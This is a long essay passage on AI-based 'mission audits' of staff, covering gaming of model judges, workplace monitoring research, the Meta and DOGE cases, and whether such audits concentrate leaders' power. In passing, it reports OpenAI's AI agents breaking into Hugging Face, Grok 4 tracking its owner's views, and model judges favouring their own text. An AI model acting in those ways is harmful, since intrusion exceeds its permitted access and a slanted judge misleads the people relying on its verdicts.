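These percentages are invented, but something similar has happened in online hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers used to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job. They stopped doing so after language models arrived. The paper also simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In that market, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation is a worst case, since real applications may still contain some evidence of ability.

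The same website gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters, which allowed a more direct measurement. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the letters became more closely tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Employers instead gave more weight to workers' past jobs on the site, which the tool couldn't change. An auditor can likewise give less weight to how staff describe their work and more to what happened to the tenants.

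Managers' own assessments face the same problem. Dellarocas warns that reviews drafted with AI all have the same fluent, confident tone, which makes careful judgement hard to tell from generic praise. If a model writes both the adviser's report and the manager's review, neither is much of a check on the other.

### How people present themselves to an AI

People also change how they present themselves to match what they think an AI will reward. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. In one, people applying to an imaginary college were told that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, those assessed by the AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 vs. 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 vs. 4.82), because they believed that an AI gives more weight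 to analysis.

In a further study, people who faced no assessment rated their approach as 5.42 for analysis, compared with 5.60 for those assessed by a human and 5.85 for those assessed by an AI. So both kinds of assessor changed people's answers, and the AI changed them more. If an employer had accepted only candidates scoring above 6, 27% of participants would have got the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

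In an exploratory analysis, that study also found that people facing assessment by an AI described themselves as less creative, less inclined to take risks and less attentive to ethical and social considerations. This is a concern for organizations with a social mission. An adviser who knows a model will read their notes might likewise record the exact arrears but leave out that the tenant was frightened. However, most of these participants described themselves only once, for an imaginary application or a small reward, whereas staff who get monthly audit feedback would have time to learn what the audit actually rewards.

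*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembles ordinary work. In it, 208 online workers wrote captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Half the workers were told that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and half that a graduate student would. Both groups knew that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption.

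| Average per caption | Written for ChatGPT | Written for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Time taken | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Share containing pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's grade, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Graduate students' grade, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote more in less time and pasted in text twice as often. It is less clear whether their captions were worse, because the two kinds of grader disagreed. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both kinds graded the captions written for ChatGPT lower, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. But longer captions often contain more detail, so adjusting for length may fail to credit those workers for detail they added. The difference is small on every measure.

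The experiment also suggests that an organization can't find out by asking staff which of them use a model. Only 13 of the 208 workers said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. When offered $1 for correctly predicting whether AI-detection software would flag their text, 29 said it would. Half of the 26 workers who had pasted text into nearly every caption said it would not.

Model judges tend to favor model-written text, which may give staff another reason to let a model write for them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Models compared these résumés with model-written versions and generally chose their own. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés.

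People react differently to such text. The graduate students in the caption experiment gave higher grades to captions with pasted text. But a study that Almog and colleagues cite found that human assessors gave lower marks to cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT.

If the same preference affects case notes, the charity's audit would reward advisers for using the judging model to write theirs. The charity could check for this with the rewriting test that detects a bias toward polished style, this time having the judging model and a competitor's model each rewrite the notes. If the scores differ, the charity could give all advisers the same writing tool, or have the model judge a list of facts taken from each note instead of the note itself.

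### Performance, stress and rule-breaking

An audit can affect how staff do their work as well as how they document it. The broadest evidence concerns electronic monitoring in general, from counting keystrokes to recording calls. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 groups of people, some in laboratories and others at work.

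| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means roughly that 55% of monitored people have above-average stress, compared with 45% of unmonitored people. The effect on performance may matter more to employers, and it is close to zero, although better performance is a main reason for monitoring. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

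The correlations varied with the setting and the design of the monitoring. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in workplaces and zero in laboratories, perhaps because students in an hour-long experiment have no job to lose. Where monitoring came with performance targets, its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.25, compared with −0.08 without them. Where the system gave people feedback, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and 0.05 with performance, though the correlation with performance could easily be chance.

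Half the studies date from 2009 or earlier, so they mostly cover systems that counted things such as keystrokes, and many of the workplace studies took place in call centres. A model that reads what people write may well feel more intrusive, but it may also feel fairer if it detects good work that a keystroke counter would miss. The studies can't show which effect is stronger.

Monitoring does sometimes help. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline captains with fuel targets used less fuel. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee report in *Cleaning House* (2015) that after 392 American restaurants adopted software for detecting theft by staff, revenue rose by about 7% and theft fell. Fuel and missing money are easy to measure, and staff mostly know what they should do about them. Keeping tenants in their homes is hard to measure, and staff often don't know what they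 should do to achieve it.

The evidence on rule-breaking is mixed. In *Stripped of Agency* (2021), Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees, and those under monitoring reported more unapproved breaks, deliberately slow work and theft. This could be because employers monitor people who already break rules, so the researchers also gave another 200 employees a chance to cheat on a task. Those who believed that software was monitoring them cheated more. Thiel and colleagues think that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for what they do, though fair treatment weakens the effect. The restaurant software probably reduced theft because it detected theft. A mission audit detects much less, so it could lower people's sense of responsibility without making misconduct any riskier.

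Auditing may also lead staff to help colleagues less, partly because they tend to shift effort toward work that is recorded. *Justice as a Mediator* (1993), Brian Niehoff and Robert Moorman's survey of 213 employees of a cinema company, found that closer observation by managers was associated with less voluntary help. But it was also associated with a stronger belief that managers were fair, and employees with that belief helped more. If the same holds for audits by a language model, their effect on helping will depend largely on whether staff think the judgments are fair.

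### Software compared with a supervisor

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared how people react to being monitored by a human and by an AI, which is relevant to a charity that already reviews some calls by hand and is considering using a model instead. In one experiment, 157 students invented attractions for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched them on a video call. The feed was really an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was producing too few ideas.

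Later, when asked for feedback, 30.9% of the students monitored by the supposed AI criticized the surveillance, compared with 6.6% of those monitored by the assistant. Students in the AI group also produced fewer ideas when working alone, an average of 6.1 compared with 8.4. In a stricter version with 117 people, where both kinds of observer stayed on the call and sent written messages, the gap was smaller, with averages of 6.2 and 7.7. People monitored by the AI felt less autonomy, but this did not explain why they had fewer ideas. Neither experiment included an unwatched group, so the results don't show how either kind of surveillance compares with none.

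The purpose of surveillance seems to matter more than whether an algorithm or a person carries it out. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre that analysed a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, their intention to quit averaged 5.20 out of 7 under an algorithm and 4.92 under a person. When it was to give them feedback to help them develop, the averages were 4.34 under an algorithm and 4.55 under a person. The differences between algorithm and person could be due to chance, but intention to quit was clearly lower when the purpose was development.

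This seems to conflict with Siegel and colleagues' finding that stress was higher where monitoring systems gave feedback. The likely explanation is that feedback can mean very different things, from a screen that shows an agent all day that they are behind to a private conversation about one call. The case for coaching is promising but unproven, because Siegel and colleagues found too few studies of monitoring used for staff development to test its effect on stress, and people who imagine a job can't report how they would feel after a year in it.

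Some people prefer to be tracked by software. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found in five experiments that participants accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they worried less about someone judging them. Both sets of results make sense if people dislike consequential verdicts that they can't discuss. The preference for software would then help a private tool that suggests improvements only to the adviser, but not an audit that sends flags to a manager.

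Context also affects trust. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed 435 European online workers three times. Algorithmic surveillance was associated with lower trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more worry about privacy, which in turn affected whether people complied, altered their behaviour or resisted. These links were stronger when workers thought the system judged them out of context. An adviser would have good reason to think this if an audit flagged their work without taking a violent partner into account.

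A loss of trust could also discourage dissent. If the model reads the charity's messages, an adviser may keep quiet about a failing project for fear of looking disloyal, and managers may not learn of the problem. No study appears to have measured this effect in a mission audit. The staff member at Co-op Legal Services who described its call scoring as dystopian spoke to a newspaper anonymously, which at least suggests that complaints don't always reach the employer first.

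### The protest at Meta

Meta's employees objected to being monitored even though the stated purpose was to teach AI models how people use computers, not to judge staff. In April 2026 the company announced that, under its Model Capability Initiative, it would install software on US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's head of technology, told staff there was "no option to opt out", according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*.

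On May 12, flyers calling Meta's mouse-tracking programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several of its US offices, and staff in Britain had already begun a drive to join a union (The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*). Digit.fyi reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told staff the company was not using the data for "surveillance or performance tracking". In June Meta let staff pause the software for up to 30 minutes at a time.

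On June 22 Meta suspended the programme after sensitive data had become accessible to everyone at the company. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations and performance data (Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026)). More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to scrap the programme. It was still on hold two months later, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned (Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026)).

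The case is weak evidence about how staff would react to a mission audit. Meta was about to lay off roughly 10% of its workforce, and some employees feared that they were training their replacements. Others worried that the software would capture passwords and immigration documents. The petition's signatures amount to about 2% of Meta's staff before the layoffs, and we can't infer from them what the rest thought. The suspension also came immediately after the data leak, not the petition.

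A promise about how records will be used may not reassure staff. In a lawsuit reported by Human Resources Director, 26 Meta employees allege that the company turned data from keystrokes, screens, messages and email into productivity scores and used them to choose whom to lay off. A judge declined to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case. The allegation is unproven, but staff at any organization can see that records collected for one purpose would be useful for another. The charity should therefore set written limits on how the records are used and keep them from anyone who decides pay.

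### What the remedies cost

**Checking reports against outcomes** is the most direct defence, because better wording in a report doesn't help tenants keep their homes. However, calling tenants after six months takes staff time, intrudes on the tenants and delays the result. Luck also affects individual results. If 80% of tenants normally keep their homes, an average adviser with 50 cases could easily have a rate between 69% and 91%. A team with 1,000 cases would usually be within about 2.5 points of 80%, so outcomes are much better for checking a team's reports than for ranking its members. Advisers might also start avoiding the hardest cases, so the charity would have to compare cases of similar difficulty.

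**Unannounced samples** catch false claims. Someone picks a few case notes at random and asks the landlord or tenant whether the recorded calls took place. If 10% of an adviser's notes contain an invented call, checking 10 notes gives a 65% chance of finding at least one, and checking 22 gives a 90% chance. Checking 22 notes for each of 50 advisers would take 550 hours at half an hour a note. Samples don't catch selective reporting so easily, because everything in the note may be true, so the charity should sample from its list of all cases, not from those the adviser chose to write up.

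Daniel Nagin and colleagues, in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), describe a fundraising company that rang people back to see whether they had really pledged money. When the company seemed to catch fewer false pledges, some employees claimed more of them, but many did not change their behavior. How employees responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them. Surprise checks that feel insulting could therefore make staff who were honest without checks less honest. DMEC's *Weighing In on Electronic Performance Monitoring*, advice from an American association for employers, says advance notice can reduce stress. The charity could announce that it checks a few notes each month without saying which ones.

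Chicago's schools used a similar check on suspected cheating, retesting selected classes under close supervision. Classes that Jacob and Levitt had identified as suspicious lost much of their earlier gain, while classes with large but apparently honest gains mostly kept theirs. Retesting therefore cleared good teachers as well as exposing bad ones. An audit should likewise count a confirmed case note as evidence in the adviser's favour.

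Interviews make prepared text less useful. Dellarocas suggests asking about a particular moment, such as when someone's influence most clearly changed a project, instead of asking them to rate their own leadership. A reviewer at the charity could ask, "What did the landlord say when you offered a payment plan?" Someone who did the work can usually answer, though people forget details, and a nervous adviser may do worse than a confident bluffer. Interviewing 50 advisers for an hour each, and spending another hour on each adviser's files, takes 100 hours. Interviewers also tend to favor people who resemble them, so they should ask everyone comparable questions and check the answers against the file.

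**Low stakes** remove much of the reason to game the audit. If it leads only to coaching, an adviser gains little from polishing a note and loses the chance to get help. But the charity then can't use the results for bonuses or discipline, and some people may ignore them. Staff also have to believe that the results will be used only for coaching. Goergen and colleagues found that telling people a human would make the final decision reduced, but did not eliminate, the change in how they presented themselves.

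Staff will guess at **secret criteria**, so secrecy may not stop them from gaming the audit. Goergen and colleagues gave participants no details about the AI, yet participants still changed their answers to suit it. The shift toward analytical answers largely disappeared when the researchers asked people to consider why their assumptions about the AI might be wrong. Staff at the charity may therefore act on rumours about the criteria, which is worse than gaming a sensible criterion. Secrecy also stops honest staff from learning what the charity wants and makes a flag nearly impossible to contest. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an earlier version of their analysis, Ravid and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes where organizations monitored more transparently and less invasively.

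Publishing the criteria makes empty compliance easier, so the charity will have to read more of the records that passed and revise its examples as advisers learn to imitate them. Publishing is still usually better. The charity can publish the criteria and the borderline examples, and keep secret only which records it will check by hand.

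## Whether mission audits concentrate control

Published criteria and promises about how the results will be used protect staff only while the people running the audit keep to them. Those people will often be the leaders whose orders the staff carry out. This raises the worry that a mission audit would mostly strengthen the leaders' control. The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever writes the criteria decides what the mission means.
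2. A language model makes it cheap to apply that reading to everyone.
3. Staff have limited leaders by using their own judgement and refusing some orders.
4. Leaders are exempt from the audit, or can change its prompt.

If all four conditions hold, "serving the mission" gradually comes to mean doing what the leaders want, and people who disagree become easy to find. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens. The evidence consists of economic theory, studies of older technology and a few cases, none of which is a confirmed mission audit.

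### Who decides what the mission means

Suppose the housing charity gets a new director who wants better relations with landlords and adds the criterion "The adviser kept the landlord's cooperation." The mission statement is still "We keep tenants in their homes", but the audit now flags an adviser who helps a tenant take a landlord to court.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that settling the meaning of a contested term is an exercise of power. When a judge or a legislature does it, people know who decided, can demand reasons and can object. If a model is used instead, some of that power passes to the people who built and deployed it. The charity's director would therefore share control with a software supplier. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention reports that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave answers that tracked Musk's posts.

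In the short run, the person who writes the audit prompt usually decides what the mission means, but leaders can't redefine it entirely as they like. English charity trustees have a legal duty to pursue the charity's stated purposes, and a regulator can step in if they don't. Congress wrote the mission of the National Endowment for the Humanities, and a court ruled against officials who had cancelled grants using a different test, though the ruling came 13 months after the cancellations.

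### What becomes cheap

A person would need 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to listen to 10,000 calls of 15 minutes each. A model could read the transcripts overnight. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an Iowa school district that in 2023 had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts". The district used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue instead of having people review each book.

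A language model saves labor only on the reading, and people still need weeks to check its flags properly. Leaders have to fund that work if they want fair verdicts, but they can skip it if they only want staff to be careful what they write.

Stored records also let leaders apply new criteria to old conduct. The charity's director could have a model check three years of calls against the landlord criterion and flag advisers for court cases that everyone approved of at the time. A human reviewer could do the same, but rarely has time to go back that far.

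### How closer oversight affects staff discretion

Economists have studied what happens to staff when their superiors know more. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A director who has the right to overrule every adviser but knows nothing about a case will usually accept the adviser's proposal, which gives the adviser real authority without formal authority.

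In their model, a leader and a member of staff each put effort into finding out which of several possible projects is good. *E* is the probability that the leader finds out, and *e* is the probability that the staff member does. An informed leader picks the project the leader likes best. An uninformed leader accepts whatever an informed staff member proposes. The staff member therefore gains from being informed only when the leader is not, and works until

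extra cost of effort = (1 − *E*) × *b*

where *b* is what the staff member gains from getting their preferred project. As *E* rises, the right-hand side shrinks and the staff member investigates less.

The following figures are invented to show the size of the effect. Suppose staff would find a workable proposal for 90% of decisions if the leader never investigated, and this share falls in proportion to how much the leader investigates. The leader's preferred project is worth 100 to the leader, the staff's proposal is worth 80 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0.

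| Decisions on which the leader is informed | Decisions on which staff have a proposal | Decisions that staff effectively make | Average value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 72.0 |
| 25% | 67.5% | 50.6% | 65.5 |
| 50% | 45% | 22.5% | 68.0 |
| 75% | 22.5% | 5.6% | 79.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100.0 |

A leader who goes from investigating no decisions to investigating half of them cuts the share that staff make by three quarters. The leader also ends up slightly worse off, because staff have stopped looking for good ideas. With these numbers, oversight benefits the leader only when it covers more than about 61% of decisions, even if it costs nothing. Few human managers could know that much about their staff's work, but a leader with a model that reads everything might.

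Aghion and Tirole also explain why a leader's overload can be useful. Staff can trust that their initiative won't be wasted if the leader is too busy to interfere much. A promise not to interfere is less credible from a leader who has time to interfere. An audit that condenses everyone's work into one page removes the overload, so the charity's advisers would need some other reason to believe that the director will leave them alone.

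The model fits a mission audit only partly. Its leader learns which option is best before deciding, whereas an audit examines records of work already done. Aghion and Tirole note that when everyone knows in advance which actions are wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking simply makes people behave better. This applies to checking for invented phone calls, but not to deciding what to do for a tenant with a violent partner, because somebody has to find out what would help.

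Better measurement can even give staff more authority. If an employer can measure results well enough to reward them, staff have more reason to find good projects and the employer has less reason to intervene. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler, who observed that in the 1980s General Electric's head office left its mature businesses largely alone and paid their managers by results. The head office was closely involved in newer businesses such as medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. A charity that could reliably count saved tenancies might likewise stop telling advisers how to save them. An audit that wrongly flags many individuals isn't accurate enough to support that change.

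Data on older technology also show effects in both directions. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied American and European manufacturers. In their theory, staff handle ordinary problems and pass difficult ones up to managers. Technology that gives staff more knowledge lets them solve more problems themselves, while technology that makes it easier to consult managers moves decisions upward. The 2009 version of the study (Bloom and colleagues) found that plant managers had more autonomy where firms used planning software, and production workers had more where firms used design software. Both groups had less autonomy where firms used data networks.

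The charity could use the same model in either way. Advisers who can privately ask it whether a case meets the criteria before they act need the director less. But if the model sends the director a report on each adviser, decisions will probably move upward. The comparison with the study is an analogy, because the networks there made it easier for staff to ask for answers, and nobody used them to judge anyone's loyalty to a mission.

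### Refusal as a check on leaders

The argument about refusal is most developed in work on extreme seizures of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought point out that people who seize or hold power have always needed others, including soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and that they fail if enough of those others refuse. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could remove this check by doing these people's jobs.

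A mission audit would leave people in their jobs, but it might help a leader identify, before giving an order, who would refuse it. Suppose 20 of an organization's 100 staff would refuse a certain improper order. Carrying it out takes ten people, and one refusal is enough to stop or expose it. The leader picks the ten at random from the staff the audit has not flagged.

| What the audit does | Staff left to choose from | Of these, would refuse | Chance that nobody on the team refuses |
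|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100 | 20 | 10% |
| Flags half of those who would refuse, and a quarter of everyone else | 70 | 10 | 19% |
| Flags three quarters of those who would refuse, and a quarter of everyone else | 65 | 5 | 42% |
| Flags three quarters of those who would refuse, and nobody else | 85 | 5 | 53% |

False flags barely hinder the leader here, so an inaccurate audit can still do harm. If an audit caught three quarters of the staff who would refuse and wrongly flagged a quarter of the rest, it would be useless for deciding pay, but it would still raise the chance of a compliant team from 10% to 42%. Catching that many refusers would be hard, because models infer intentions poorly from ordinary messages. Real leaders also choose people they already trust, so the chance without an audit is probably higher than 10%.

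Refusal is an uneven check in any case. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order, but the refusals made the dismissal a public scandal that badly damaged Nixon.

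Staff use their discretion to refuse good orders as well as bad ones. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many local officials used theirs to keep schools segregated for years. An adviser who quietly gives less help to immigrant tenants is using discretion too. A mission audit that reduces discretion will reduce refusals of both good and bad orders, and how much it reduces each depends on its criteria. Aghion and Tirole say contracts or the law should protect employees who refuse to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal.

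### Reported monitoring of US federal staff

The case closest to the feared kind of audit comes from the US government in 2025, though its central claim is unconfirmed. Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the Trump administration, lists press reports that DOGE staff were using AI to scan emails and private messages at the Environmental Protection Agency for "anti-Musk, anti-Doge, or anti-Trump" statements. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, senior officials reportedly warned employees that someone was secretly recording their virtual meetings.

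The Environmental Protection Agency disputed this, telling Reuters in April 2025 that it was looking at AI to make the agency more efficient but was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials could scan messages without basing personnel decisions on the results.

Staff who believe a model is auditing them may stop criticizing the president in writing even if no such model exists, and a court would then have no prompt or output to examine.

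The same group also connects monitoring at the State Department with a presidential order from February 2025. It says the order calls for dismissing any foreign service officer who "dissents from or contradicts" the president's foreign policy. The order's wording is narrower and makes failure to "faithfully implement" the policy a ground for discipline. A diplomat who argues against a policy in a memo and then carries it out has dissented but has implemented it faithfully. The department has had an official channel for such memos since 1971, and a model auditing staff against the broader wording would flag everyone who uses that channel.

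### The dismissals at OpenAI

An employee's duty to the mission can differ from their duty to management, even in an organization that talks constantly about its mission. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to the work (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). No model audit is known to have been involved.

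Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They write that they acted "in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time", and that the company had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organizations. They say that if conduct considered normal one month is a ground for dismissal the next, everyone is left guessing what is allowed.

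Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was for the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. According to the letter, Mikita Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but has not said publicly what information the three allegedly mishandled (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Outsiders therefore can't tell which account is more accurate.

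Suppose someone had audited the same emails to METR against two criteria:

- The employee helped outside experts check that the company's systems are safe.
- The employee shared sensitive information only through approved procedures.

Both criteria are reasonable for a company whose mission is for artificial general intelligence to benefit all of humanity. A leak of security details could help an attacker, so the rule on information can serve both the mission and management. But the emails might meet the first criterion and fail the second. The verdict would then depend on how the company had ranked the two and whether the procedures were clear when the emails were sent. If management alone sets the ranking, it can settle every such conflict in its own favor.

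A company's leaders can also change who speaks for its mission, and an internal group can watch over the mission only as long as they want it to. OpenAI created a mission alignment team in 2024 to promote its stated mission, then disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The article doesn't suggest that the team audited anyone.

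### Whether leaders escape the audit

Most deployed systems judge junior staff, and leaders tend to decide how the system changes. In the VA contract tool, every recorded correction to the prompt produced more flags, and nothing suggests that people whose contracts were wrongly flagged had any say.

Leaders would be hard to audit even if they agreed to it. They make many important decisions in conversation, and lawyers will want to keep some of the leaders' records confidential. Models may also rate leaders too highly. When Rilke and Sliwka had a model rate chief executives based on almost no information, it gave hardly any of them a low rating.

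One reported case suggests that leaders may switch off software that examines them. In 2019 the South China Morning Post described Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared officials' bank records, property and other data to find signs of corruption. It had reportedly caught 8,721 officials since 2012 in trials covering 30 counties and cities, after which several local governments switched it off. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single newspaper report, the system was not a language model, and the trials may have ended for other reasons. But it is consistent with leaders' incentive to avoid scrutiny.

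### How an audit could limit leaders instead

The argument so far compares a mission audit with staff who are free to use their judgement, but many staff don't have that freedom. Their managers judge them privately, by unwritten standards that vary from one manager to another. The charity might have ten team managers, each with a different idea of what the mission requires. An adviser whose manager dislikes arguments with landlords already has to avoid them. A mission audit would move power from these managers to the people who write the criteria. That would concentrate control in the charity as a whole, but it could well be an improvement for an adviser with an unfair manager.

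Written prompts also leave evidence. The groups that sued over the humanities grants could show the court the exact question Justin Fox had asked ChatGPT. If Fox had judged the descriptions without ChatGPT and rejected the ones that seemed wrong, it would have been much harder to prove what standard Fox had used. Prompts become evidence only if someone keeps them and a court or regulator can demand them, but a manager who acts on private dislike seldom leaves any record.

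Published criteria can bind leaders as well. Suppose the charity's director privately promises a donor to empty a block of flats, and tells advisers to encourage the tenants to leave. Under the published criterion, the audit will flag every adviser who obeys without looking for a way for the tenant to stay. Advisers can cite the criterion when they refuse, and trustees will see from a sudden rise in flags for one building that something is wrong. This works only if the director cannot rewrite the criterion first and the trustees see the results.

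Aghion and Tirole's theory supports this side too. They start by observing that shareholders have little control over boards, that top executives may dominate the boards, and that these executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. The people above don't know enough to object. If a model makes it easy for a director to learn what advisers are doing, it also makes it easy for trustees to learn what the director is doing. Real authority would then move from the director to the trustees, who are usually there to exercise it.

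Auditing only a few leaders also avoids many of the problems that false flags cause. If a director makes 300 recorded decisions a year and the model wrongly flags 5% of them, the trustees get about 15 false flags. They could read all 15 decisions in full in a day or two, and the director could explain each one at a meeting. An adviser with 15 false flags might find it much harder to get anyone to listen to an explanation.

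People outside an organization often want to check whether its leaders are following its mission but have too little information. Fortune reported that twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them join the argument in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Their brief accused it of betraying its mission. In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on one of its models until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A regulator with the leaders' records could use a language model to look for evidence on either side of such disputes.

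The main obstacle to auditing leaders is getting the records. Democracy Forward sent dozens of requests to more than ten federal agencies, asking for the instructions given to AI systems used in personnel matters, their outputs, and any studies of whether the systems worked. It was still waiting for a meaningful response when it published its account. Leaders usually control the records of both staff and leaders, so they can easily audit staff, but anyone who wants to audit the leaders needs their consent or a legal right to the documents.

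The argument that mission audits concentrate control is therefore strong where leaders control the criteria, records and results, and fairly weak where other people control some of these. Its first two premises are mostly true of any mission audit. The premise about refusal is partly true, since refusal sometimes protects bad conduct. An organization can make the last premise false, but only deliberately, because leaders have little reason to audit themselves.

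### Designs that divide control

No published study compares ways of dividing control over a mission audit, so the entries below are judgements.

| Design | What it helps prevent | What it costs | How a leader could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit leaders too | One standard for staff and another for leaders | Auditors see confidential matters | Decide by phone |
| Separate those who write criteria from those who see results | Wording a criterion to catch a particular person | False flags take longer to correct | Put pressure on both groups |
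| Outside custody of prompts and logs | Secret changes and lost evidence | Fees, and another copy of sensitive data | Run a private audit on the same records |
| Report only on groups | Singling out people who disagree | No individual coaching | Compare reports before and after someone leaves |
| Staff consent to changes | Sudden redefinition of the mission | Delay, and a veto for people who like a lax criterion | Change the model or the records instead |
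| Several different models | One supplier's slant | More disagreements for people to settle | Write a loaded question that sways every model |

Outside custody works best if the custodian keeps dated copies of the prompt, the model version, the list of records and the outputs. An adviser could then show that a flag came from a criterion added after the work was done. The charity should also have a rule against applying new criteria to old work, except to clear people.

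But controlling who holds the official prompt doesn't stop a director from running an unofficial one. Anyone who can export a year of messages can ask any model about them in an afternoon. Sahil Lavingia wrote the VA contract tool within a day of starting work, and Fox's question was one line long. Restricting bulk access to the records therefore matters more than guarding the prompt. Managers can still open individual case notes when their work requires it.

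Reports on groups can reveal individuals' results by subtraction. If the model flags 3 people in a team of 12, and 2 of the remaining 11 after someone leaves, the director can guess that it had flagged the person who left. Reporting once a year on teams of at least 30, with percentages rounded to the nearest ten, would hide most such changes. A small charity may not have a team that large, so it could report only on the whole organization.

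**Staff consent** has a legal precedent. In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council to represent them needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. The charity could require elected staff and trustees to agree on any new criterion, with an outside person deciding if they can't agree within a month. This would also help a leader who wants a stable standard, because staff could see that the leader can't change it alone.

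**Using several models** offers less protection than one might expect, because they can share a bias. All seven models that Mao and colleagues tested were biased against people sceptical of AI. Among the simulated boards, only the sceptical ones resisted handing executive decisions to AI agents. They approved such proposals 5.4 percentage points less often than ordinary operational proposals, while trusting and neutral boards approved them 15.8 and 17.1 points more often. The simulation is weak evidence about real boards, but a panel of models with this bias could mark down the staff most likely to object to the audit.

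Separating the people who write the audit's wording from those who review its flags makes it harder to learn from errors, because the reviewers see the false flags but can't fix the wording that caused them. The charity could let reviewers send the writers each disputed case with the name and team removed. In a small office, the writers may still recognize the case.

Auditing leaders probably takes the least work of the six, since there are few of them. It also gives the director a personal reason to insist on fair criteria and a proper appeal. If the director starts making every awkward decision by phone, trustees can ask for a short written reason for each decision above a certain size and compare those reasons with what happened.

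Another option is to let the director open an individual adviser's results only after giving a written reason and getting a trustee's signature, with the adviser learning of it within a week. This follows from what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which a superior may overrule a subordinate but finds it burdensome to do so. These requirements would usually deter a director who was merely curious, but not one with evidence that an adviser was taking money from landlords.

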